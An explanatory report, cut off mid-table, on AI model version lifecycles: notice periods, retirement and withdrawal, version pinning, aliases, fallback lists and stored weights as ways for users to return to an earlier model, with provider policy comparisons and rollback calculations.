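# Notice Periods, Version Pinning and Preserved Weights as Ways Back to an Earlier AI Model

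## What a model version is and what going back to one requires

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, able to write, program, analyse documents and operate other software. A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and sell access to them. They release new versions several times a year and shut old ones down. Users usually move from an old model to a newer one, but sometimes they have to go back. A company may discover after release that its new model is faulty or dangerous, or a government may order the model off the market. People who depend on it then need a substitute, and the obvious one is the version they used before. Whether they can have it back depends on what a version consists of, who holds it, and whether anyone is still running it.

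### From weights to an answer

Every model has at its core a very long list of numbers called its *weights*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that during training, data passes through layers of simple connected units, and when the model makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections, each of which is a weight. The weights are like the slider positions on a mixing desk after weeks of rehearsal. No single slider accounts for the sound, but anyone who wrote down all the positions could bring the sound back.

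A model's weights are stored in a file. Running the model requires loading that file onto specialised chips, with software that uses the weights to compute a reply to a user's text. Many frontier developers never release the file. According to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, people usually use these closed models by typing into a web page or by having programs send requests through an *application programming interface* (API), without access to the weights. For example, an insurer's software might send every incoming letter to a model and get back a label such as "claim" or "change of address". Each request contains the letter, some instructions and the name of a model, and that name is the insurer's only control over which model answers.

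A model's responses depend on the surrounding software as well as the weights. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for programmers who use its Claude models, lists some of this software: a router that directs requests, classifiers that check them for danger, and sampling logic that picks each next word from the candidates the model has scored. Anthropic can change any of these without changing the weights, and it tells customers that such changes sometimes cause small shifts in behaviour.

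*Safeguards* are the protective parts of this machinery, and they can differ between products that use the same model. Claude Fable 5, which is on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5, which is for approved organisations, share one underlying model. Anthropic surrounded Fable with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about topics such as hacking or dangerous biology, and lifted some of those protections for Mythos. When one of Fable's classifiers flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

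A chat or coding product wraps the model in standing instructions, default settings and rules about how much of a conversation to keep. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to a lower default for how hard the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief. Anthropic reversed the setting and the instruction and fixed the bug, without having to bring back an earlier model. The problems did not affect programs that called the same models directly through the API.

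If a fault is in a setting or a classifier, a repair may be enough. Going back to an earlier version becomes the serious option when the fault is in the weights, or when nobody can find it quickly enough.

### Names that move and names that stay put

A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model. `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` is a snapshot, and the last eight digits are its date. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for that model, the purpose of a snapshot is to "lock in a specific version" so that behaviour stays consistent.

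An *alias* is a name that the provider can point at a different snapshot. One example from OpenAI's *Changelog* is `chat-latest`, which OpenAI keeps pointed at the newest model in ChatGPT. A program that calls it can start getting a different model even if nobody has changed the program.

*Pinning* means writing an application to call one named snapshot instead of an alias. The insurer pins when its programmers type the snapshot's full dated name into their code. Similarly, a teacher might assign the third edition of a textbook rather than "the latest edition" so that the page numbers in the lesson plan stay correct.

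Aliases and snapshot names are easy to confuse. `claude-haiku-4-5` is an alias, while the similar-looking `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its snapshot names with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI's `gpt-5.6` is an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`. Pinning a name also does not prevent every change in behavior. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images. It kept the same model names and advised customers who send images to rerun their tests.

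### Retirement and withdrawal

*Deprecation* is the announcement that a model will be withdrawn. The model still works after the announcement. *Retirement* is the planned end of access, after which requests to the model fail. The time between the two is the *notice period*, or deprecation window. Suppose the provider emails the insurer in March to say that the model it uses will stop working at the end of June. The email is the deprecation, the months until the end of June are the notice period, and from 1 July, after the retirement, the insurer's requests return errors.

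Companies use different terms for the stages of a model's life. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* calls the last stage "retired", OpenAI calls it "shutdown", and Amazon, whose cloud service offers models from several developers, calls it "end of life". Anthropic also labels a model "legacy" when it no longer gets updates and may be deprecated later. In conversation, people often call a model "deprecated" when it is already gone, which is wrong by both Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions.

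*Withdrawal*, by contrast, is the unplanned removal of a released model because of a fault, a danger or an order. People say "pulled" or "discontinued" for both. For example, a provider withdraws a model if it takes it offline within an hour of learning that strangers can extract private data from it. The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 was also a withdrawal.

When a developer retires an old model, its replacement is newer and already running, and customers have had time to try it. If the developer instead withdraws a new model, whatever it can offer in its place is likely to be older, and customers may find out when their software breaks. Promises of notice give little protection against withdrawals, and OpenAI exempts cases where "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Notice of the old model's retirement helps only indirectly, by lengthening the period when both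 models are running, which is when users can step back most easily.

A *predecessor* is an earlier version from the same developer that could take over, and a *rollback* is moving users back to it. If the insurer had switched its letter-sorting from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5 and then lost Fable, Opus 4.8 would be the predecessor, and sending the letters to it again would be the rollback.

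### Live, stored and deleted

A predecessor is in one of three states. It is *live* if it is answering requests, *stored* if the developer has kept its weights but is not running them, and *deleted* if the weights are gone.

Developers have a practical reason to store old models instead of running them. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with the number of models served. Storing a model's file is cheap by comparison and leaves open the possibility of running it again. According to Anthropic, Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models on their platforms, so a model retired from Anthropic's own API may still be available elsewhere.

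*Restoration* means putting a stored model back into service. Besides the stored weights, the developer needs spare chips, software that can still run the old weights, safeguards good enough for today's attackers, and a name that applications can call. A deleted model can't be restored. The developer could train again, at enormous expense, but the new model would almost certainly have different weights and behave differently.

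### Why software teams keep the last working release

In ordinary software, going back to an earlier release is routine. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) explains that new releases cause outages so often, even after careful testing, that Google assumes any of them may contain a bug. When a team reasonably suspects an error, it returns to the last working release before investigating, which gives it time to think. People make mistakes when they write quick repairs under pressure from angry managers, and Hilton had seen such repairs fail or make matters worse.

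Some systems have no earlier version to return to. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's reliability handbook, explains that engineers must then find the defect, patch it and release the patch during the outage, so users almost certainly suffer for longer. The chapter's main advice is to give a new release to a small share of users first. This limits the damage and keeps the old release running beside the new one when trouble appears.

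Hilton says a rollback must be easy and people must trust that it is low-risk, so a team that has not done one for a few weeks should do one for practice. The systems around the program must also remain compatible with the old release. If a new release changes the database layout, for example, the old program may never have been tested with it. Hilton recommends an intermediate release whose only change is that it can handle the new layout, so that the team always has a safe version to return to.

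AI applications can have the same problem. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a way to send the model further instructions while it is still answering. A firm that built its product around this feature would have to rewrite part of the product before switching back to an earlier model without it.

One of two differences between an AI model and the software Hilton had in mind is who holds the old versions. Google's teams hold their own old releases. The insurer can return to last month's version of its own code whenever it likes, but it cannot return to last month's model, because the provider holds the only copy. Open-weight models are the exception. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, so users can keep an old version for good. For the same reason, the developer cannot take an open-weight model back after release, as NTIA and Bengio and colleagues both point out.

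The other difference is that nobody can read a model's behaviour off its code, so people have to try an earlier model to learn what it does. With ordinary software, a programmer can compare two releases, find the lines that changed, and often see whether the old release has the same bug as the new one. Two models may run on nearly identical code and still behave differently because of their weights, which come from training data rather than written instructions. Bengio and colleagues add that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform in real use.

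This weakens the idea of a "known-good" release, which Hilton's method relies on. For a model, "good" mostly means that people have used it for some time without noticing the problem, and they may not have looked for it. A *shared fault* is one that both the withdrawn model and its predecessor have, so rolling back does not remove it. If the insurer's new model reads handwritten sevens as ones, the previous model may have done so all along.

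### The argument in six premises

Notice periods, version pinning and stored weights all help keep some earlier version within reach. This suggests that withdrawing a bad model is bearable, because users can go back to the previous one and put up with somewhat worse results for a while. That inference depends on all of the following premises.

1. A predecessor still exists.
2. It is live, or the developer can restore it in time.
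3. Applications can call it.
4. It does the work well enough.
5. It lacks the fault that led to the withdrawal.
6. Someone with the power to order the return does so.

The argument is relevant to the objection that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI, because a society is more willing to switch off a model it can replace.

Promises to keep weights support the first premise, notice periods mainly support the second, and stable version names support the third. None of them supports the other three. A company could keep every model it ever made, all running under their original names, and still have no predecessor that is both useful and free of the fault.

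The fourth and fifth premises are also in tension. A slightly older model probably does the work nearly as well, but its developer probably trained it on similar data by similar methods, so it is more likely to share the fault. Going back further may avoid the fault. But if the fault is a dangerous ability, an older model may lack it only because it is less capable overall, in which case it may not be able to do the work either.

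As for the sixth, an order to take one model down does not put another into service. The official or executive who can order the removal may have no authority to order a replacement, or may never consider it.

The premises can also hold for one user and fail for another. An older model probably sorts letters well enough for the insurer. But a laboratory that used the new model for work no earlier version could do would be unable to move that work back to an older version, even if every old version were still running.

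## Notice periods and how long earlier versions stay in service

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic told users of Claude Opus 4.5 that the model would stop working on 22 January 2027. A customer who switched to Claude Fable 5.2 on hearing this had two months to change back, but had no promise about Fable 5.2. If Anthropic had found a serious fault in Fable 5.2, it could have withdrawn the model the same day.

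A notice period gives users warning before they lose an old model and keeps that model running so they can return to it, but it gives no warning that a new model will be withdrawn.

### What providers promise

AI developers publish retirement rules, and so do the cloud companies that rent out their models. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has two sets. *Model lifecycle* covers models that joined its Bedrock service on or after 7 September 2026, and *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers earlier ones. Microsoft runs a comparable service called Foundry. Google sells its Gemini models through Google Cloud and the Gemini API. Previews on the Gemini API get at least two weeks' notice, according to a reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's developer forum.

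In the table, a generally available model is one the provider supports for everyday business use, and a preview is an early release that customers try at their own risk. Specialised variants are adapted to one kind of work, such as chat or programming.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Minimum time in service | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants and image generators; as little as 2 weeks for previews | None stated | Safety or compliance concerns can shorten all of these |
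| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | One year, as a tentative date for each model | None stated |
| AWS, models on Bedrock since 7 September 2026 | 6 months for most models, 45 days for the others | Varies by model | Customers may lose access after 15 idle days; GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms, including the safety exception |
| AWS, earlier models on Bedrock | 6 months | 12 months | Same idle rule; the price may rise after 3 months' notice |
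| Microsoft | 60 days; 30 days for previews | 18 months, or less for some models | Compliance or security problems can shorten the notice |
| Google Cloud | No fixed number; Google sets the date once the next stable version is out | None stated | New access closes one month before retirement |

The Microsoft and Google Cloud rules date from May 2026. In September, news.baeke.info (2026) still gave about 18 months as the typical life of a model on Foundry, but the retirement schedule that Microsoft published in June gives about twelve months to every generally available OpenAI model dated December 2025 or later. GPT-5.5, for example, runs from 24 April 2026 to 23 April 2027.

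OpenAI counts its notice period from the day it announces a retirement. Anthropic does too, but for each current model it also lists a date, one year after release, before which it does not expect to retire the model. A Claude model released last month should therefore have about eleven more months, while one more than a year old has only the 60 days' notice. An OpenAI model with no shutdown date has six months' notice at any age. On paper, Anthropic's promise is longer until a model is about six months old, after which OpenAI's is longer.

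The safety exceptions are troubling because they can remove the notice period when users most need it. Companies wrote them so that they could retire a dangerous old model quickly, which is reasonable. But if a developer withdraws a new model and then finds that the previous one shares a fault with it, the exception lets the developer remove the previous model just as quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* still included a promise to give "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but OpenAI had dropped that sentence by mid-November. Anthropic states no exception, but its promise covers only planned retirement, so it would not have applied to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

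During the notice period, a model may also be available only to some customers. Once a model on Bedrock enters its notice period, AWS turns away new customers, and existing ones may lose access after 15 days without using it. Existing customers also can't buy new reserved capacity for it, which a large firm would want if it had to move all its traffic back at once. Microsoft closes a model to new customers twelve months after launch. It treats a subscription as an existing customer only if that subscription has run that exact version before, so a company that opens a new subscription counts as a new customer.

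These rules are awkward for anyone who keeps an old model as a backup. Once the insurer from the earlier examples had moved its letter-sorting to a new model, it would naturally stop sending letters to the old one. On Bedrock, it might then lose access to the old model after two weeks.

### Why developers retire models at all

Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new releases, since every live model occupies chips that could be running a newer one. In September 2025 OpenAI cited declining usage for its retirements, and in April 2026 it cited reliability and an easier choice of models. In *Deprecation notice*, the OpenAI forum thread about the April announcement, one developer called OpenAI's explanation "simply not a good enough reason", and another complained about "the repeated loss of stable fallback paths".

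### What customers have actually received

Anthropic's notice periods were short at first, grew longer, and are now short again. In autumn 2024 it gave users of its first models, Claude 1 and Claude Instant, 63 days' notice. In 2025 it gave 181 days for Claude 2 and Claude Sonnet 3, 189 for Claude Opus 3, 76 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 114 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Since December 2025, every Claude model with a fixed retirement date has had between 60 and 62 days, at or near the minimum. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026 but six months later had still not set a retirement date.

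Claude models vary more in how long they stay in service. Claude Haiku 3 lasted just over two years. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 each ended exactly one year after the date in their names, so a customer would be unwise to count on more than Anthropic's one-year minimum.

OpenAI has usually kept to its six-month notice period. It gave 183 days' notice for GPT-5, from 11 June to 11 December 2026, and 182 days for GPT-5.1. A few very old models with declining usage got a year.

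GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are the notable exception. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that both models and their mini versions would leave the API on 14 January 2027, giving customers 92 days' notice, about half the promised minimum. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), an article for people who run websites, notes the shortfall and says OpenAI gave no reason for it. A customer started a thread about the missing notice on the OpenAI Developer Forum on 30 October, and nobody had replied by 23 November. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reports that the January date still stood on 26 November.

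OpenAI probably treats the six months as a target that it can miss, because neither of the two explanations its rules offer for a shorter notice fits well. The three-month class is for specialised variants and image generators, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are neither. The safety exception would allow a shorter notice, but OpenAI has not invoked it, and would be unlikely to keep selling a model for three months if it thought the model too dangerous to keep for six.

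OpenAI also changes the rules. Between August and November 2026 it added image generators to the three-month class. GPT Image 1.5 had received 182 days' notice in June, and GPT Image 2 received 92 in November. OpenAI has also moved other announced dates. It had said that existing customers could start new fine-tuning jobs (further training of a model on their own examples) until 6 January 2027. It later brought the cutoff forward to 15 December.

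Other providers have also given less notice than their stated minimums. AWS promises six months for older models on Bedrock, but its list shows between 31 and 43 days for several Claude 3, 3.5 and 3.7 models in regions outside the United States. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026, eleven days after announcing that it would, according to ModelsLab, a company that sells access to AI models. Google's minimum for previews was two weeks.

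Some shutdown dates have been postponed, giving customers more time. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a developer asking for help was planning for a shutdown on 17 June 2026. By May, Google Cloud had postponed the date to 16 October at the earliest. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced a new round of deprecations on 1 December, with automatic routing for the Gemini 2.5 models.

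Of these companies, Anthropic promises the shortest notice for its main models but has the best record of keeping that promise. For someone planning a way back to an earlier model, a reliable 60 days may be more useful than a promised six months that is sometimes only three. Still, OpenAI's shortest recent notice for a main model was a month longer than Anthropic's usual notice.

All of these rules concern access through an API, and people who use a chat product get less protection. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT and did so 15 days later, on 13 February, but kept the model available through the API. It removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October, again without changing API access. A company whose staff use ChatGPT may therefore lose access to an earlier model months before a company whose software calls the same model through the API.

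### One model with several retirement dates

Cloud companies can keep a model in service for months after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own API on 30 November 2026, but AWS plans to keep it on Bedrock until 8 April 2027, 129 days later. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 from its API on 5 August 2026, and the model stays on Bedrock until 8 January 2027.

Microsoft can retire an OpenAI model later or earlier than OpenAI does. In June 2026, it planned to keep GPT-5 until 6 February 2027, 57 days after OpenAI's date, but to retire GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, 92 days before OpenAI's. The gap can be wider for fine-tuned models. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o together with the original in January 2027, while Microsoft's schedule lets customers run theirs until October 2027.

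Google's retirement dates have also differed between the Gemini API and Google Cloud. A customer asked in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* why Google listed a shutdown date of 20 October 2026 for that model on Google Cloud but none on the Gemini API. The image generator Imagen 4 had an end date of 30 June 2026 on Google Cloud. On the Gemini API, Google announced on 15 June that it would shut the model down on 17 August (Tech Dev Notes, 2026).

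A later retirement date on another cloud gives that cloud's existing customers more time with a model, but it usually doesn't help anyone else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 entered its notice period on Bedrock on 8 October 2026, and AWS has turned away new customers since then. A firm that had used the model only through Anthropic's API could not move to Bedrock on 30 November to keep it. It would have needed to start using the model there before 8 October.

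### How far back a user can go

Suppose a developer releases a new version every *r* days and keeps each version live for *L* days. The latest version has a fault, and someone discovers it *D* days after release. The version *k* generations back came out *k* × *r* days before the faulty one, so on the day of the discovery it is *k* × *r* + *D* days old. It is still live if

*k* × *r* + *D* < *L*.

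Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The gaps are 84 and 69 days, so *r* is about 77. Anthropic's tentative dates make *L* at least 365.

Suppose someone had found a serious fault in Fable 5.2 on 5 December, when *D* was 26. Fable 5.1 was then 69 + 26 = 95 days old, and Fable 5 was 84 + 69 + 26 = 179 days old. Both were well under 365 days, so both were live. There was no third earlier version because the series only began in June. If Anthropic kept releasing versions at the same pace for long enough, four earlier versions would be live 26 days after a release. The fourth would be 4 × 77 + 26 = 334 days old, and the fifth, at 411 days, could already be gone.

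By the same calculation, Fable 5 should still be available if a fault comes to light within 212 days of Fable 5.2's release, which means before 9 June 2027. Fable 5.1 should be available for 296 days, until 1 September 2027. After that date, Anthropic could have retired both models, provided it gave 60 days' notice.

A predecessor can have a different product name, since any earlier Claude model could in principle do some of the work. This table lists the Fable and Opus models that were live on Anthropic's own API in early December 2026.

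| Predecessor of Fable 5.2 | Earliest retirement date | Days left on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2027 | 291 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2027 | 270 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2027 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2027 | 186 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2027 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2027 | 132 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2027 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 January 2027 | 48 |

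Sonnet 5.5, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and Haiku 4.5 were also in service. Approved organisations could use Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview as well. Sonnet 4.5 had left service five days earlier.

The last column shows how long a user could stay on the earlier version after going back to it (*L* − *k* × *r* − *D* in the formula). A company that went back to Opus 4.5 on 5 December would have had to move again within seven weeks. On Fable 5.1 it could have stayed for nearly nine months, long enough for Anthropic to repair or replace the faulty model.

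A model can stay in service past its earliest retirement date. Haiku 4.5 reached that date on 15 October 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as fully supported on 3 December. Since 15 October, though, only the 60-day rule has protected it.

### When the way back closes

The next table varies the three quantities. The fourth column, *L* − *D*, shows how many days before the faulty release a user can reach.

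| *L*: days each version stays live | *r*: days between releases | *D*: days until discovery | *L* − *D* | Earlier versions still live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 77 | 26 | 339 | 4 |
| 365 | 77 | 180 | 185 | 2 |
| 365 | 77 | 300 | 65 | 0 |
| 365 | 30 | 26 | 339 | 11 |
| 365 | 30 | 300 | 65 | 2 |
| 365 | 180 | 26 | 339 | 1 |
| 548 | 77 | 300 | 248 | 3 |
| 120 | 77 | 26 | 94 | 1 |
| 120 | 77 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

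If releases speed up and *r* falls from 77 days to 30, the number of live predecessors rises from four to eleven. The reach stays at 339 days because *L* − *D* does not depend on *r*. The user gets more versions from the same stretch of time, and neighbouring versions are likely to be more alike.

In an extreme case, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. A customer who found a fault in GPT-6.1 Sol on its first day could return to the previous model, which was only a week older.

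A shorter *L* directly reduces reach. Microsoft's move from 18 months to 12 for newer models cuts reach by about half a year. Specialised variants can be withdrawn much sooner. Microsoft's schedule dates GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, to 14 January 2026, and OpenAI shut it down 190 days later, on 23 July.

If a fault is found while the model is still the newest, *D* is smaller than *r*, so the previous version is certain to be live whenever *L* is at least twice *r*. With a release every 77 days, a life of 154 days would be enough, and Anthropic's one-year minimum is more than double that. Some faults are found this quickly. For example, OpenAI fixed the image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna three days after releasing them.

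If a fault takes longer than *r* to surface, newer versions are already available, and users can move to one of those instead of going back. If the newer versions inherited the fault, the developer has to withdraw several models together, and users need a version from before the fault first appeared. With a new version every 77 days and a life of one year, a fault that stays hidden for 180 days still leaves two clean versions, assuming it was new in the release where it was found. After 300 days it may leave none. One-year lives therefore work well when faults are found quickly, but badly when faults go unnoticed and carry over into later versions.

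The formula assumes that every version lives equally long, but a provider may instead wait until a new version is out before giving notice on the old one. Google Cloud's rule for stable models works this way: when it listed Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, Google Cloud had announced no retirement date for it. If the provider gives *N* days' notice as soon as the replacement appears, the old version's life is *r* + *N*, and the condition for going back one generation shrinks to

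*D* < *N*.

Users then have only the notice period in which to discover a fault and still return to the previous version. They would discover many faults in six months, but fewer in 60 days.

According to ModelsLab, Google gave eleven days' notice that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview, less than two weeks after releasing its successor. The two models therefore overlapped for less than four weeks. Anyone who found a fault in the successor a month after its release could no longer return to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, although the older, stable Gemini 2.5 Pro was still running.

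Some of Microsoft's customers have a similarly short overlap between versions. Microsoft makes the official replacement for a retiring model available about 90 days before the retirement, but only about 30 days before for customers with reserved capacity. Its cloud for government agencies usually offers a single version of each model, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives. An agency that discovers a fault after the overlap ends cannot go back to an earlier version of that model, even if companies on the ordinary cloud still can.

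Providers can postpone a model's retirement, as Google did with Gemini 2.5. A developer that withdrew its newest model could do the same to keep the previous one in service. No provider has promised to do this, and Microsoft tells customers that it grants no extensions.

Customers can also shorten the window unintentionally. A company that moves off Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock and stops sending it requests may lose access after 15 days, which would make *N* 15 for that company, even though the model stays live there until April 2027. A small weekly test request would presumably preserve access, and it would also serve as the regular rollback practice that Hilton recommends for ordinary software.

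## Fixing an application to one model version

Keeping an earlier model running helps an application only if the application can call it. The model name in the insurer's code determines what happens to the letters when the provider releases a new version, retires an old one or withdraws a faulty one.

### Three events, seen from the application

When a new version comes out, an application that names a snapshot keeps using the old one. The insurer can test the new version on last month's letters and change the model name in its code once the results look right. An application that names an alias switches versions whenever the provider points the alias at a new one. For example, Google pointed `gemini-flash-latest` at Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. Google promises two weeks' notice of such switches by email. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview*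 said that aliases usually moved within a week of a release, and recommended snapshots for anything in production.

When a model version is retired, calls to an alias usually keep working, because the provider has already moved the alias to a newer version. Calls to the retired snapshot fail. Anthropic's API returns a 404 error, the code that web servers use for a missing page. Some aliases, though, belong to a single version and disappear with it. OpenAI will shut down `gpt-5` and `gpt-5-2025-08-07` on the same day, and Anthropic will retire `claude-opus-4-5` together with its dated snapshot.

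When a snapshot is withdrawn, applications that name it start getting errors, while those that name the older snapshot are unaffected. The programmer Willison (2026) recorded when this happened to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026. Willison had a script sending "hi" to `claude-fable-5` about once a minute. The call at 9:57 pm got a reply, and the next one, at 9:59 pm, got a 404 error with a message recommending Opus 4.8. Anthropic's other models kept working.

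| Name in the code | New version released | Old version retired | New version withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old snapshot | No change | Errors, or a redirect to a newer model | No change |
| New snapshot | In use once the owner edits the code | No change | Errors until the owner edits the code |
| Alias for the newest version | Moves when the provider moves it | No change, if the alias has moved | Errors, unless the provider points it at the old version |

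So a withdrawal hurts the customers who upgraded promptly, while those still on the earlier version may not notice it. An insurer that waits a few months before adopting each new version is still using the one it would otherwise have to return to. But in those months it gets the older model's results, and if it waits too long, the old version may be retired before it has switched.

Aliases do have one advantage in a withdrawal, because the provider can point the alias at the previous version and switch every application that uses it back at once, without code changes. Google and Anthropic define their aliases as pointing to the most recent version, which after a withdrawal would be the predecessor. But this is an interpretation of definitions written for ordinary releases, and customers would depend on the provider to make the switch quickly.

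### Second choices written in advance

The owner of an application pinned to a withdrawn model can repair it in minutes by changing the model name, provided that someone is at work to do it. Fable 5 became unavailable on a Friday night. According to the newsletter writer Zieminski (2026), Anthropic restored it on 1 July, nineteen days later. An application with no other model configured would have failed for all that time unless someone changed the name.

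The usual remedy is an ordered list of models. The insurer's might work like this:

1. Send the letter to `claude-fable-5-2`. If a label comes back, file the letter.
2. If a 404 error comes back, send the same letter to `claude-fable-5-1` and alert the programmer on duty.
3. If that fails too, send the letter to `claude-opus-4-8`.
4. If all three fail, put the letter in a clerk's tray.

Suppose Anthropic withdraws Fable 5.2 at ten in the evening. When a letter arrives a minute later, the request to Fable 5.2 fails and Fable 5.1 labels the letter instead. If the withdrawal covers the whole Fable series, both requests fail and Opus 4.8 labels the letter. The list includes a third model because a withdrawal can cover several models at once. The June order covered both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so a list of only those two would have left no model available.

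The alert in step 2 matters because Anthropic returns the same 404 error for retired and withdrawn models. If there were no alert, the insurer might use its second-choice model for weeks without knowing it, or fail to check whether the fault in the first model had already damaged some of its files.

Anthropic offers a ready-made version of such a list, but only for refusals. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a customer can name up to three models to try in order when a safety classifier declines a request. If the model is overloaded or the server fails, the customer gets the error. A withdrawal would presumably count as an error too, so the insurer should write its own list.

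Anthropic's conditions for its own feature are still a good guide to what can go wrong with a homemade list. Every model on the list must accept the request as written, including any special features. The backup also needs a large enough usage allowance. The insurer should check this carefully, since after a withdrawal the backup would have to handle all the letters, not just the refused ones. Long conversations also lose Claude Fable 5.1's earlier reasoning in the handover, because it is kept in blocks that Opus 4.8 cannot read and Anthropic drops them before the older model takes over.

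A list of model versions goes out of date as the models retire. OpenAI's API attaches a `shutdown_date` to models scheduled for retirement, which a program can check every night. Microsoft recommends that customers of its Foundry service keep an inventory of each application's model version, backup and the person responsible.

A list of this kind doesn't help when a model is faulty but still available. The model returns a normal reply with the wrong label, so the program has no error to react to. Someone at the insurer has to notice the mistake and move the second name to the top of the list.

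### What a pin leaves free to change

Anthropic makes the firmest commitment, stating that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change". OpenAI lists only one name for GPT-6 Astra, `gpt-6-astra`, so customers have no dated name to choose.

Even Anthropic's commitment does not cover the serving software, where faults can be serious. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at the worst point, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A customer who had pinned Sonnet 4 still got worse answers, even though the weights were correct throughout.

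Numerical precision can change too. A provider can quantize a model by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4. The model then takes up about a quarter of the memory and costs less to run, but it may answer differently. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 study of this kind of substitution, lists models a provider might serve under an advertised name, including quantized copies, smaller models from the same family, fine-tuned variants and models from another family.

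Hidden instructions are the easiest part to alter because the model itself doesn't have to change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chatbot Grok ran with modified instructions on the social network X three times in 2025. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. The insurer is less exposed to such changes because its own programmers write the instructions that go with each letter.

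Safeguards change as attackers find new methods. A stricter classifier might block a claim about a chemical spill that the same snapshot processed last month. Someone who goes back to an old model therefore gets the old weights with the current safeguards.

The last thing that can change is which settings a request may contain, such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. The API itself has dated versions, and Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings in the version dated 21 October 2026. Under that version, a request that includes them gets an error, whichever model it names. Customers on earlier API versions can still use them with older models. If the insurer had sorted letters with Opus 4.6 at a temperature of zero, and then adopted the new API version along with a newer model, it would have to restore both the old API version and the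 old model name to go back exactly.

Settings can also change for one route to a model and not another. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for very short answers from its GPT-4.1 models if they were sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. It still accepted such requests from programs that called OpenAI directly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues noticed because their monitoring requests, which asked for a single token (a word or piece of a word), stopped working.

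### Names that led to a different model

Google has repeatedly redirected requests for one named model to another. On 4 April 2025 it released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, a paid preview with a date in its name. On 6 May it released a newer preview and redirected the older name to it. Google's announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, presented this as a convenience: "no action is required to use the improved model".

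Some customers had put the dated name in their code to avoid such changes. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one customer described requesting the March version and getting cut-off, unusable text. The customer spent hours looking for the mistake in their own code, but the `modelVersion` field returned with each answer showed the May version. Others in the thread complained that a still newer preview was worse at legal reasoning, so not every customer found the newer models "improved".

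Another forum user, H_Express, reported that a free experimental endpoint, `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25`, still led to the original March model. Google then paused free access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, citing high demand. On 26 June it shut down the experimental model and redirected both dated previews to the stable `gemini-2.5-pro`, which meant the March preview's name had led to three different models in under three months.

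In Google's defence, these were only previews, but in 2026 it extended the practice to generally available models. The later entries in this table come from Releasebot, which republishes Google's notices.

| Name in the request | Model that answers | From |
|---|---|---|
| `gemini-3-pro-preview` | `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` | 9 March 2026 |
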